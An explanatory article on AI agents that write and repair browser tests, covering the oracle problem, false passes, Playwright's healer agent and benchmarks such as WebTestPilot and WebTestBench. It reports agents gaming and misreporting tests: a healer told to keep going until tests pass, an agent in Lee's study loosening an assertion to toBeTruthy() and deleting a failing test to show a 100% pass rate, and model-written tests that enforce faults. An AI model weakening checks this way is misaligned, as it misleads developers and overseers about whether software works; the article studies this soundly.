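# AI agents that write end-to-end tests, test environments and infrastructure code, and how far tests can be trusted when the same model wrote the code

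## What a test checks and where its expected result comes from

Software testing means running a program under known conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers long did this mostly by hand, but since the early 2000s they have increasingly written tests as code, which a machine can run thousands of times a day. Large language models (LLMs) now write a good deal of that code, and often the same model also wrote the program being tested. The tests may then pass because the model misunderstood what the software was for and wrote both the program and the tests to match that misunderstanding.

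Tests differ in how much of the program they run. A *unit test* covers something narrow, such as a single class or method, according to O'Reilly's *Unit Testing*, which follows Google's usage. An *end-to-end test* uses the whole running application as a user would, usually through a browser. For example, it might open a page, fill in a form, press a button and check what appears. End-to-end tests are slower and fail more often for reasons unrelated to the code. *Larger Testing*, Graves's chapter in Google's book on software engineering, explains that the company runs them anyway because unit tests leave out the real network, the real data and the configuration. Configuration changes are the leading cause of major outages at Google, and in 2013 an untested network configuration caused a global outage.

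*Continuous integration* (CI) is the automatic building and testing of software each time its code changes. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in the same book, describes how Google came to rely on it. At one point in 2005, more than 80% of releases of the server behind Google Search contained bugs that affected users and forced a rollback. The team's lead then required tests with every change and had them run continuously, and within a year emergency releases fell by half. People look at such a system only when a test fails, so they don't notice when a test passes that should have failed.

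Before any test can run, the program needs an operating system, packages, services and settings, which together make up its *test environment*. For software that runs in the cloud, engineers often also write files that declare the servers, networks, storage and permissions it needs, and a tool then creates them. This practice is called *infrastructure as code* (IaC). According to Abseil's *Continuous Integration*, a team should continuously integrate changes in operating systems and cloud services as well as changes in its own code.

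An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or clicking in a browser, and reads the result before choosing the next. The *harness* is the program around the model that supplies the prompt and tools and determines when the task is finished. If the harness treats the task as finished when the tests pass, the tests guide the agent's work as well as check it. A *self-written test* is a test written by the same model that wrote the code it checks.

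### The parts of a test

Bender gives a very small example of a test, which creates a calculator, uses it to subtract 5 from 2, and compares the answer with −3. Creating the calculator is the set-up, and the subtraction is the action. The expected result is −3, and whatever supplies it is the *oracle*. The line that compares the actual result with the expected one, and fails if they differ, is the *assertion*. Larger tests have the same parts, with more set-up and longer chains of actions.

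Now take a website on which the staff of a company book meeting rooms. The requirement is that the site must refuse overlapping bookings of a room. Two bookings overlap when each starts before the other ends. An agent writes the site, but its code refuses a request only if an existing booking of that room has the same start time. The agent then writes an end-to-end test:

- Set-up: start the site with one room and an empty calendar.
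- Actions: book the room from 10:00 to 11:00, then request 10:00 to 11:00 again.
- Oracle: the site must refuse the second request.

The second request has the same start time as the first, so the site rejects it and the test passes. Later, someone requests the room from 10:30 to 11:30. The code compares only the start times and accepts the booking because 10:30 differs from 10:00, so two groups have the same room at 10:30.

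The test correctly expects the site to refuse the second 10:00 booking, and the site does. A coverage report, which lists the lines of code that ran, would probably show no gap, because the test makes the code accept one booking and refuse another. But an agent that takes "overlapping" to mean "starting at the same time" has no reason to try a booking at 10:30. When a test passes on software that does not meet its requirement, as it does here, the result is a *false pass*.

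People produce false passes in the same way. According to Graves, the engineer who writes a unit of code at Google almost always writes its unit tests too, and the test data tends to reflect that engineer's biases. Self-written tests were common long before language models, but now a model may write both the code and the tests without any colleague reading either.

### The oracle problem

Running a program shows what it does, but testers need another source to tell them what it should do, and for most programs no complete and reliable one exists. Testers call this the *oracle problem*. The standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 work by William Howden. It points out that researchers have made great progress in generating test inputs automatically, but that this doesn't establish whether the resulting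 outputs are right.

The survey also gives definitions that help with the booking case. Let *a* be a record of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded. A test oracle *D* is a function that accepts or rejects such records. It may have no answer for some of them. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Then *D* is sound if

*D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*,

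so that everything it accepts really is correct, and complete if

*G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*,

so that it accepts everything correct. An unsound oracle lets wrong behaviour through, and an incomplete one rejects right behaviour. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls these two errors the miss and the false alarm, and concludes that an oracle is a fallible aid to a decision. Outside trivial cases nobody has *G* to compare with.

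*D* and *G* agree on the run that the agent's test made. The false pass came from a run that the test never made, and soundness doesn't protect against that. Suppose the agent adds another test that requests 10:30 to 11:30 when 10:00 to 11:00 is already taken, and expects a confirmation. The site confirms and the test passes, but this time the oracle is wrong. So a false pass can come from a missing action or a wrong expected result, and a single misreading of the requirement can cause both.

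Barr and colleagues count configuration, platform settings and database contents as inputs to a test, because they can change what the program does. Test environments and infrastructure code therefore affect what a test checks. For example, a test that passes on an empty calendar doesn't show that the program works when the calendar has events.

### Whose word makes the expected result right

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) is a literature review that sorts model-written oracles by their source of authority, meaning what someone would cite to defend a pass or a fail. Earlier reviews had mostly sorted them by form or by the technique that produced them. The table applies each of the review's seven sources to the request for 10:30 and gives the number of studies that mainly rely on it.

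| Source of authority | What it would be for the booking site | Studies (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| A written requirement | The sentence "refuse overlapping bookings of a room" | 35 |
| The present implementation | What the site's code does now with a 10:30 request | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | A guess from how booking sites generally behave | 17 |
| A person | The office manager, who looks at the calendar and decides | 7 |
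| A reference program | A separate booking system that receives the same requests | 5 |
| An earlier version | Last month's release of the site | 2 |
| Crashes and malformed output | An error page in place of an answer | 0 |

Mughal and Bilal searched three bibliographic databases on 31 May 2026 and found 2,436 records, 2,245 of them unique. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, screened the titles and abstracts and kept 178. The two reviewers then screened all 178, along with a sample of 207 the model had rejected, without seeing its decisions or each other's. In the sample they found one study that it should have kept. After reading full texts they included 54 studies, and in August 2026 they found 29 more by following citations from those. They included only peer-reviewed work.

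Of the 83 studies, 42 reach a verdict without a specification. That majority is too small to rely on, because Mughal and Bilal estimate that their filter may have excluded about four eligible studies, and if all four used a specification, the studies without one would be a minority. The figures also count research designs, so a widely used tool counts the same as a prototype, and they don't measure how often agents in companies rely on each source. Still, in a large part of the field, models decide what is correct without a written statement of what anyone wanted.

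Taking a test's expected result from the current code is risky because that code is what the test is supposed to check. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, studied how strongly the current code influences a model's assertions. They took code and tests from 24 Java projects, made faulty versions of the code and wrong versions of the assertions, and had four models judge assertions and write new ones. The models mostly captured what the code did, even where that differed from what it should have done. They did up to 15% better when tests had descriptive names written by developers than when an automatic tool had named them. This suggests that models infer intended behavior partly from names, and a function name like `refuse_overlapping` gives them more to go on than `check2`. The models tested, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini,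 are old by now, and newer ones may well infer intent better, but inferring it from names is still guessing.

Where a test's expected result comes from is a separate question from how the test is judged to pass or fail. In 65 of the 83 studies, the model writes something, usually an assertion, that another program executes. In 16, the model looks at the output and decides whether the test passes. If the model guessed the expected value when it wrote an assertion, the result depends on a guess as much as the model's opinion of a screenshot would, even though an executed assertion looks more objective.

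Mughal and Bilal say that the source of a test's expected result limits how far the test can be trusted. They present their ordering of sources as a conceptual claim, with no error rates behind it. Even a test with the best source can be wrong. The booking test ranks highest in their scheme, because anyone defending its expected result would point to the written requirement, but its pass was false because the test relied on the agent's reading of that requirement. Their coding rules also count a description of intended behaviour as a specification whoever wrote it, as long as people can inspect it, so a test plan that an agent wrote for itself would qualify. People can read such a plan and object to it, which is an advantage over a guess the model never writes down, but the plan doesn't add a second opinion.

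A reference program has a similar weakness, because its value depends on how independently it was written. Some recent systems have one model write several versions of a program and take the answer they agree on. Mughal and Bilal rank this as the weakest form of reference.

### Regression tests and tests for faults that exist now

A *regression test* treats a program's present behaviour as correct and fails when that behaviour changes. According to Barr and colleagues, regression testing relies on the assumption that the previous version can serve as the oracle. This is often sensible, because software that people have used for years is mostly right and a change that breaks it is worth knowing about. The assumption also makes tests easy to generate, because a tool only has to run the program and record what happens.

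A test that is kept only if it passes on the current code cannot find a fault already in that code. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this the "Regression Only Trap". They separate *hardening* tests, which pass today and protect against later changes, from *catching* tests, which find a fault in the change being tested. A tool that keeps only passing tests can produce only hardening tests, because a generated test that exposes a fault fails, and the tool then repairs or discards the test.

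Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured what this does when the code is wrong. They took 145 changes from the history of three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults in them, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed and that some other test could detect. A model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. The researchers ran each test on both versions and used the two outcomes to sort the tests into four classes. The rows below apply these classes to the booking site, where somebody has already booked 10:00 to 11:00.

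| Test | On the agent's code | On corrected code | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–11:00 must be refused | passes | passes | weak |
| 10:30–11:30 must be refused | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| 10:30–11:30 must be accepted | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| 11:00–12:00 must be refused | fails | fails | invalid |

Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the model's tests were fault-enforcing and only 2.4% to 4.8% were fault-revealing. Most of the rest were weak or invalid. The usual tools would have discarded the fault-revealing tests because they failed on the faulty code the model was given, but the researchers kept them to count them. In one case from SciPy, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the call raised that error.

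A fault-enforcing test fails when a programmer finally repairs the fault, which makes the correct code look wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests through the later changes of each project, and 83% to 91% still accepted their fault at the end. The faults were artificial, and the model had to cover changed lines of code without a separate statement of what the change was for. The results apply quite closely to a model asked to write tests for finished code, but the shares could be lower for an agent that has a written requirement.

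Catching tests, which are meant to fail when a proposed change contains a bug, need a source of expected results outside that change. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the previous version of the code and then a person. In one workflow, a model reads a proposed change with its title and summary, infers what the change is for, and lists ways the attempt could go wrong. It adds those mistakes to copies of the old code and writes tests that pass on the old code but fail on the faulty copies. The system then runs the tests on the actual change. A failure shows that behaviour has changed, which may be what the engineer wanted, so the team asked the engineer. Of 41 engineers asked, 8 confirmed a real bug, and 4 of the 8 bugs would have led to serious failures. The other engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss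 the question.

One in five is a respectable yield for bugs that had not yet reached users, and the misses seem to do little harm. But the method relies on comparing the code with an older version. If room booking is a new feature, no older version of it exists, so the 10:30 fault has to be found by checking the code against the requirement.

Another precaution that takes little effort is to make sure you have seen a test fail, as Mark Seemann recommends in a January 2026 essay on the ploeh blog. Programmers who write the test before the code do this as a matter of course. When the code already exists, they can break it briefly, watch the test fail, and restore the code. This exposes assertions that could never fail, which Seemann warns even a proper review of the test code may miss. It would not have exposed the booking site's bug, because the 10:00 test fails when the comparison of start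 times is removed and passes when it is restored, while the 10:30 slot can still be booked.

### What a pass can mean

CI shows the same green mark for every pass, but the mark can stand for quite different facts.

A passing test can mean that the code meets the requirement, at least for the cases the test tries. This holds only if the expected result is right and the test includes actions on which a wrong program would behave differently from a right one. A test that requests a 10:30 booking and expects a refusal meets these conditions for one kind of overlap. It would still pass on code that mishandles a short booking inside a longer one, so a tester who wants to cover the whole requirement has to keep thinking of more cases.

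A passing test can mean that the code agrees with the test author's reading of the requirement. The agent's own test showed this on the day the agent wrote it. This agreement is useful evidence when the test's author could easily have read the requirement differently. How useful it is depends on how statistically independent the two readings are, and they may be barely independent when one agent writes both the code and the test.

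A pass can also mean that the code has not changed, at least in what the test exercises. Three months later, the 10:00 test is part of the suite and CI runs it after every change. With each pass, the team learns that the site still refuses a second booking with the same start time. That is useful, particularly if somebody has been rewriting the calendar. But the site also still accepts the booking at 10:30, which the test doesn't check.

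## How agents write, run and repair browser tests

An agent can learn how to use a web application by trying it out, but to test the application it needs another source for what the application should do.

Playwright, a free tool from Microsoft, lets programmers write browser tests as code and runs them in Chromium, Firefox and WebKit, the engine behind Safari. Version 1.56, released in October 2025, added three "test agents". A *planner* explores the application and writes a test plan, a *generator* turns the plan into scripts, and a *healer* repairs scripts that fail. Each consists of instructions and browser tools that a general coding agent, such as Claude Code, loads to take on that role. The same model can therefore fill all three roles, and it may also have written the application.

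The roles have barely changed since. Playwright's documentation described the planner in the same words in June 2026, and Playwright's *Release notes* list no change to the three agents up to version 1.65. Microsoft has meanwhile built another way to do the same work. According to Releasebot's *Playwright Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the notes that includes dates, Microsoft released a command line for coding agents in January 2026, and a later version let agents step through a failing test and read a recording of it. Playwright's *Skills*, a set of guides that a coding agent can install, covers generating, running and debugging tests, so an agent can now do these tasks without the three roles.

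### How an agent sees the page

Browsers keep a description of each page for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. This *accessibility tree* lists the page's elements, each with a role, such as button or checkbox, and usually a name, such as "Submit". Playwright gives agents a text snapshot of the tree instead of a screenshot, with a short reference for each element. In an example for Playwright's command line, an agent adds two items to a to-do list and then ticks a checkbox with the command `check e21`, where `e21` is the checkbox's reference.

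To find the same element on every run, a saved test uses a *locator*, a description that Playwright matches against the current page. The locator `getByRole('button', { name: 'Submit' })` finds a button called Submit wherever it is on the page. Many older scripts instead give a path through the page's code, roughly "the second button in the third box", which can fail when someone adds a box.

The tree leaves out some information, so an agent that reads only the tree won't notice white text on a white background, for example. Snapshots can also be wrong. A July 2026 update fixed a bug that had dropped the names of some buttons. Since Playwright 1.65, text that the browser doesn't render no longer counts towards an element's name, so upgrading can break a locator even if the application hasn't changed.

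### From a seed test to a script

The planner starts from a *seed test*, a short script that does the set-up the application needs and serves as an example for later tests. It also takes a request such as "Generate a plan for guest checkout" and, optionally, a requirements document. Then it explores the application and writes a plan in Markdown, a text format that people can read without special software.

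Playwright's documentation illustrates these stages with a to-do list application. The first scenario in the plan has three steps: click the input field, type "Buy groceries" and press Enter. The plan lists four expected results, and the generator turns each into one or more assertions.

| Expected result in the plan | What the script checks |
|---|---|
| The item appears with an unticked box | The text "Buy groceries" and a checkbox are visible, and the checkbox is unticked |
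| The counter shows "1 item left" | The text "1 item left" is visible |
| The input field is empty and ready for the next entry | The field has no text in it and has the keyboard focus |
| The controls for the list appear | A checkbox named "❯Mark all as complete" is visible |

The generator performs the steps in the running application as it writes the script, and checks its locators and assertions against the live page. In the last row, the checkbox is named "Mark all as complete" in the plan, but its name in the script begins with an arrow character, which the generator probably found on the page.

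The expected results also need a source. The example plan cites a seed test but no requirements document, so "1 item left" came either from watching the counter or from the model's general idea of a to-do list. This result is uncontroversial, but if the counter had ignored the first item and shown "0 items left", a planner that records what it sees would have put that in the plan. The generator would then have confirmed it against the live page, and the test would have passed. A plan drawn only from exploration records what the application does, so it produces a regression test even if the plan's headings read like a specification.

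Playwright can also do this more directly, by storing a snapshot of a page and comparing later runs with it. By default, a test with no stored snapshot saves one and fails, which prompts somebody to look. Version 1.64, from October 2026, changed an optional mode so that such a test saves the snapshot and passes. In that mode, whatever the page shows on the first run becomes the expected result.

Charoosaei and colleagues cite an experiment on short functions in which tests found 25% of faults, but only about 14% when the model had written them from the faulty code. The figures don't apply directly to the planner, which works from a running page and may not read the code, but the risk is the same if the page is faulty.

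A requirements document can help the planner recognise when a page behaves incorrectly. If it says that a site must refuse overlapping bookings, the planner has reason to expect a refusal even after watching the site accept one. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gives some evidence that models use requirements this way. It took ten real bugs from a Java library and had five models write checks from a requirement for each. The checks agreed more often with the requirement than with the program. However, few teams have requirements this specific to a bug. The researchers wrote each one by hand after comparing the faulty code with the fix, so it described the exact behaviour that had gone wrong.

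Playwright's documentation lists the requirements document as optional "context" and gives no rule for cases where the document and the page disagree. If the plan follows the document and expects a refusal that the live page doesn't give, the assertion fails. The documentation warns that generated tests may contain errors at first, which the healer can fix. So a correct test of a faulty application can reach the healer looking just like a badly written test.

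### What the healer does with a failure

The healer replays the failing steps, looks on the page for an equivalent element or route, and edits the script. The documentation gives a new locator, a different wait and a "data fix" as examples of edits. The healer then reruns the test and repeats the cycle until the test passes or it reaches a limit. If it concludes that the feature is broken, it marks the test as skipped.

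*Write automated tests with Claude Code using Playwright Agents* reproduces part of the healer's instructions, which favour getting tests to pass. The healer has to keep going until the test runs without errors. If an error persists and the healer is highly confident that the test is correct, it marks the test `test.fixme()`, which makes Playwright skip it, and adds a comment on what happens instead of the expected behaviour. It may not ask the user questions, and should "do the most reasonable thing possible to pass the test". The word "reasonable" might stop a careful model from changing a correct expected result, but an agent that quickly finds an edit that passes can finish without checking whether the application is at fault.

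debbie.codes' *Fixing Failing Tests Automatically with Playwright's New Healer Agent* describes a run on a suite with nine failing tests. The author went to get a sandwich, and came back to 104 passing tests and 3 skipped ones. In one case the test looked for a text box where the application now had a combobox, a field with a list of choices, and the healer changed the script to match. In another, a test expected a heading that fitted a certain pattern, but the page had two separate headings, so the healer loosened the pattern. A third test failed because the server didn't respond to a save. The healer skipped that test and noted a likely server problem.

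The note about the server is useful, and much better than a false pass. But a skipped test doesn't fail the run, so CI stays green and somebody has to read the comment to learn about the problem. The test also stays off after the server recovers, until somebody turns it back on. The two headings could be a redesign or a mistake. The page looks the same either way, and the post doesn't mention anyone checking.

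### Four failures and their repairs

The table lists four changes that make a browser test fail. For each, it compares a repair that preserves what the test checks with one that stops the test from reporting a bug.

| What changed | Keeps the test's meaning | Erases a bug report |
|---|---|---|
| The "Save" button now reads "Store" | Click "Store" and still check that the item is there after a reload | Click "Store" and drop the check on the item |
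| The page takes 7 seconds to load, up from 2 | Wait longer, if nobody needs a faster page | Wait longer, although the requirement sets a limit of 3 seconds |
| The order total is 50, and the test expects 45 | Expect 50, after somebody confirms a price rise | Expect 50 because the page shows 50 |
| The "Export" button has gone | Delete the test, after somebody confirms that the feature was withdrawn | Delete or skip the test because nothing else stops the failure |

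For the slow page, the total and the missing button, the edit can be the same in both columns. Whether the repair is good or bad depends on what somebody wanted, and the agent can't learn that from the page, even with a closer reading or a better model. It has to look elsewhere, for example in the requirement or the message that came with the code change, or ask.

The renamed button is the easiest case, and a common one. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) cites earlier studies in which recorded browser scripts broke mostly because locators no longer matched or the page's structure had changed, and less often because a feature had been removed. *ReproBreak* (2026) found 9,572 changes to locators in 359 code repositories, so people spend real effort updating them. An agent that only updates locators saves them work at little risk, provided the test still checks what the click did. If the agent picks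 the wrong button, or the programmer has attached the label to the wrong function, that check should fail.

A slow page is harder to judge, because the time limit in a test is often a default. Playwright retries an assertion until it holds or time runs out, and in an example from its release notes the limit is five seconds. The team may never have decided that five seconds is the longest a user should wait. Agents can also be too strict about speed. *GUITester* (2026), which describes a system for finding defects through the interface, reports that agents sometimes counted pages that took six or seven seconds to load as defects. A team that cares about speed has to write down the limit and keep the healer from raising it.

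A changed total is the most dangerous of the four. The test is meant to check the number on the page against the right one, and an agent that copies the page's number into the test removes that check. When an assertion fails, Playwright's recording shows the agent the expected and received values side by side, which makes it easy to replace the first with the second.

When a feature is missing, the healer has fewer options. It can look for another way to get the same result, which is sensible if the designers have moved "Export" into a menu. If there is no other way, its instructions point to skipping the test with a comment. This keeps a record of the problem, but the skipped test no longer fails, and that failure may have been the only warning that the feature was missing.

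### How often repairs hide faults

The closest thing to a measurement comes from a single system, which Lee (2026) studied in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*. Its five cooperating agents chose what to test in a large business application, wrote Playwright scripts, ran them and repaired the failures without human help. Over 126 days, the system produced 300 reports covering 636 individual test runs, 204 of which passed.

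Lee sorted the work into ten groups of related tests. In seven groups, every remaining test eventually passed, one group on the first attempt and the other six after one to seven rounds of repair. Two of these seven results are doubtful. In one, the agent replaced the assertion `toBe(5)`, which accepts only the number 5, with `toBeTruthy()`, which also accepts 4, 6 and nearly everything else except zero and empty values. In the other, the agent failed several times to repair one of two tests, then deleted it in the seventh round, and the final report showed a pass rate of 100%. Counting these two groups as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%.

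Two out of seven is too small a sample to estimate a rate for other systems. Lee also did all the sorting alone. The study counts repairs that could hide a fault, and doesn't establish that the application had a fault behind either of the two. Still, it shows that an agent told to keep going until tests pass will sometimes weaken or remove them, and that the usual summary of passes and failures doesn't reveal this.

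Lee proposes that a person should approve any change that alters an assertion's meaning or reduces the number of tests. A program can look for both kinds of change by comparing the test files before and after a repair. This seems a good rule, and it should take fairly little reviewing time if most repairs only touch locators and waits. It would have stopped both doubtful repairs. It would probably also have sent the loosened heading pattern on debbie.codes to a person, who might have needed ten seconds to approve it.

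Lee also argues that this is a fundamental boundary, which better prompts and more capable models alone can't remove. That is right for an agent that sees only the test and the page, because it lacks the information to tell whether a change was deliberate. An agent that can also read the requirement and the history of the code may be able to work out that a price rise was deliberate, and more capable models should be better at this. A person can also supply the missing information.

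Most other research on test repair can't show how often faults go undetected, because it assumes that the code is right. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) studied 500 real cases from 15 Java projects in which a code change had left a test out of date. The task is to update the test to match the new code, so a repair that matches a faulty change would count as a success. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) describes MockMill, a test generator that makes the same assumption by default. When a test fails, MockMill asks the model to fix the test, and on repeated attempts it requires a significantly different approach. Users who suspect a real bug can inspect the failures themselves.

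These choices are reasonable for maintaining tests of code that people already trust, but poor for code that an agent has just written. Researchers could measure the danger by taking an application with a sound test suite, adding faults alongside harmless redesigns, running a healer on the failing tests, and counting how many faults it hides by making tests pass or skipping them. Playwright's documentation gives no such figure for its healer.

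### WebTestPilot and tests that start from a requirement

Agents can also avoid much of this repair by deriving their checks from a written requirement each time. *WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a requirement in ordinary language into steps, each with a condition that should hold beforehand, an action, and an expected result. A model turns the condition and the expected result into assertions in an extended form of Python. The system checks the condition, performs the action in the browser, then checks the result. It treats any failed check as a bug.

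The assertions refer to *symbols*, which are structured records of things on the page. For a shop, the model might define a product with a title, a price and a quantity, and a cart as a list of products. When the requirement says "the product is now in the cart", the system reads the product's details from the product page, and reads the cart both before and after the click. It recognises the two views of the cart as the same page at different times. Then it can check that the old items are still there, that the new one has joined them, and that

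*subtotal after = subtotal before + price × quantity*.

An equation handles some changed totals better than a fixed number does. If the shop raises a price from 45 to 50, the equation still holds and the test needs no repair. If the subtotal leaves out the new item, the equation fails. But the equation tests only whether the pages agree, so the test still passes when the product page and the cart show the same wrong price.

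Teoh and colleagues use symbols partly because models are unreliable when they judge a page freely. They showed five models the same screenshot of a shopping cart, ten times each, and asked whether the cart contained only one item. They got seven different answers. Such errors matter more in long tests. If a model judges each step correctly with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it judges all *n* steps correctly with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, that is about 36% for 20 steps. With symbols, a model still has to read the values from the page, but ordinary code compares them.

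In their main experiment, the researchers wrote 100 requirements for four open-source web applications, based on the applications' user documentation. They planted one bug for each requirement, modelled on real bug reports: missing elements, wrong data, buttons that did nothing and links that led to the wrong place. WebTestPilot, running on GPT-4.1, completed 99% of the tests in versions without the planted bugs, compared with 64% for the best of three earlier systems. It caught 96% of the planted bugs, and 96% of its alarms were right. PinATA, the only one of the three earlier systems that could detect bugs, caught 69%, and 26% of its alarms were right.

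The team also recreated 23 real bugs from GitHub. WebTestPilot caught 22 of them and PinATA caught 15. At China Mobile, WebTestPilot checked an unfinished warehouse application against the product requirements in 33 minutes and found eight bugs. Five were problems with data, such as a supplier list that came up empty. Another was a form with two "Warehouse Name" fields, which a healer might adapt the test to instead of reporting.

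These are strong results for a model that is now well behind the best, but the setting was favourable. Every planted bug lay on a path that some requirement described, and the requirements suited the applications because the researchers had written them from the applications' own documentation. The 96% is therefore a share of the bugs that a good requirement leads to, and is weak evidence about bugs outside the requirements.

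WebTestPilot also separates finding a button from judging the result, so a renamed button can change how the system carries out a step without changing the result it checks for. It found the right element in 39 of 40 cases where the interface had changed, while ordinary Playwright scripts found it in 29. If the button has been removed, the step fails and the system reports a bug, which is correct unless the requirement is out of date.

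WebTestPilot's option to retry failed assertions could bring back the healer's problem. When an assertion fails, the model can write a new one in case the first was a mistake. With enough retries, a weaker assertion that passes may replace a correct one that caught a bug. Teoh and colleagues set the limit to one in their experiments. They also describe an alternative in which the model writes several assertions in advance and the majority decides. That seems safer, because a failure doesn't give the application extra chances to pass.

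The method depends heavily on the quality of the requirements it starts from. Teoh and colleagues assume that requirements are complete, with every condition, action and expected result in order, but they also tested what happens when the text is worse. GPT-4.1 completed 93% of the tests when the text had typos and filler words. It completed 70% when a tenth of the sentences were missing, and did no better when the researchers only restyled or shortened the text. Real requirements often leave out steps that seemed obvious to the person who wrote them. WebTestPilot has a setting that lets the model fill in these steps, but their expected results are then again the model's own guesses.

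## How many real bugs agents find through the browser

WebTestPilot caught 96% of the bugs planted in four applications, but for each bug, Teoh and colleagues had given it a requirement that led to it. An agent testing a newly written application often has only the user's short request and no list of things to check. How many bugs it finds then depends on three abilities, which the booking site can illustrate.

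- **Carrying out a written test.** Told to book 10:00 to 11:00 and then request 10:30 to 11:30, the agent has to find the right fields and buttons and do the steps in order.
- **Thinking of what to test.** If nobody has written that test, the agent has to come up with the overlapping request itself.
- **Recognising a defect.** When the site confirms the 10:30 booking, the agent has to realise that it shouldn't have.

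An agent that fails at any one of these may report no bug, so its final report doesn't show which ability was missing.

### Four measures

Suppose a careful person writes ten checks for the booking site, and the site fails four of them. An agent writes its own list, which includes seven of the ten. It reports three failures. Two are real, and the third is a false alarm caused by a page that hadn't finished loading.

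- *Coverage* is the share of the person's checks that the agent also listed: 7/10, or 70%.
- *Precision* is the share of the agent's reported failures that are real: 2/3, or 67%.
- *Recall* is the share of the real failures that the agent reported: 2/4, or 50%.
- *F1* combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which gives 57% here. It is low if either one is low.

F1 can mislead when failures are common. An agent that reported all ten checks as failures would have 100% recall and 40% precision, so its F1 would also be 57%. It therefore helps to compare an agent's F1 with that of a tester that flags everything.

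### Carrying out a written test

Early agents struggled even with complete instructions. In April 2025, Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues gave agents 113 plain-language tests for three web applications (*Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?*). Professional testers had written 62 that should pass, and the researchers altered some of these to make 51 that should fail, for example by telling the agent to click a "Cancel" button that didn't exist. Their better agent, PinATA, running on GPT-4o, gave the right verdict 71% of the time. That fell to 61% when a failure verdict counted as right only if the agent stopped at the same step as a human tester. PinATA also wrongly reported failures in 43% of the tests that should have passed.

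Some of the agent's errors came from how it operated the browser. For example, one site suggested towns as the user typed, but the agent entered the whole name at once and never got the suggestion. Models have since become much better at operating browsers, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

False alarms have been a more persistent problem. *From Runnable to Shippable* (May 2026) describes a small trial on ten working and ten broken applications, with two tests for each. The agent was right in all 20 evaluations of broken applications, but raised 5 false alarms in 20 evaluations of working ones. In one case it was supposed to click the add button on a calculator, but it searched for the word "Add" when the button showed "+". An agent told to repair working code can break it, so the researchers seem too generous when they call this kind of error conservative but safe because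 it only triggers an unnecessary repair. The perfect record on broken applications is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a tester that missed one fault in ten would still get 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time.

### Thinking of what to test

*WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) measures how well agents come up with their own checks. It uses 100 applications built with Lovable, a service that turns a written request into a working website. Human annotators wrote 1,750 checks, tried them all and recorded 448 failures. If an application had fewer than three faults, the annotators changed the request or had Lovable add features until it had at least three. The failure rate therefore doesn't show how faulty Lovable's sites usually are.

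The checks fall into four kinds. The last column gives the range of coverage across the ten models tested.

| Kind of check | Example | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | A user can search and see results | 76–83% |
| Constraint | Two users can't reserve a room for overlapping times | 40–54% |
| Interaction | A message appears after a successful booking | 36–50% |
| Content | All pictures on a page about iPhones show iPhones | 36–61% |

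Models listed about 80% of the functional checks, most of which they could take straight from the request, but only about half of the constraints, which people often leave unstated because they seem obvious.

The set-up probably lowered coverage somewhat. One agent could list at most 20 checks, and the human lists averaged 17.5, so the agent had little room for guesses that didn't match. It also wrote its list from the request alone, without opening the application, while the annotators adjusted theirs after using it. An agent that explored the site first might have listed more of the human checks.

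A second agent then carried out the checks through Playwright, without screenshots. GPT-5.1 had the best F1, 26.4%, with a recall of 33.3% and a precision of 25.8%. About a quarter of the human checks were failures, so an agent that reported failures at random would have had about the same precision. The comparison is rough, because the published scores appear to be averages over applications, but it suggests that a developer could learn very little from a failure GPT-5.1 reports. Kong and colleagues found that agents often mistook slow page updates for faults. Agents also tended to pass a check when they saw no clear evidence either way, which can easily produce false passes.

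When the researchers supplied the human checklist, F1 rose from 26.4% to 46.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 21.9% to 49.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the difficulty had been in thinking of the checks. Recognising faults was clearly hard too, because an agent that marked every check as failed would have scored about 41%. Both models did best on constraints, with F1 scores of 59.2% and 66.7%. A broken constraint, such as a site accepting overlapping bookings, is easy to recognise once someone has written the check for it.

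Newer models do better when given the checklist. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra an F1 of 58.2%, with a recall of 74.6% and a precision of 55.1%. NorthCUA-Pro, a model whose training included testing web pages, has an F1 of 60.3%. Neither model had to write the checklist, so these results don't show how far the 26.4% would rise today.

### Exploring without a checklist

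Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, dropped the checklist and let agents explore. Their August 2026 benchmark, CATTest, contains 102 applications that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from long, detailed requests. The model wrote each application once and was not allowed to run it. There are 190 known bugs, spread over 79 of the applications. In a shooting game, for example, pausing during the countdown between waves doesn't stop the countdown, and the pause screen then gets stuck.

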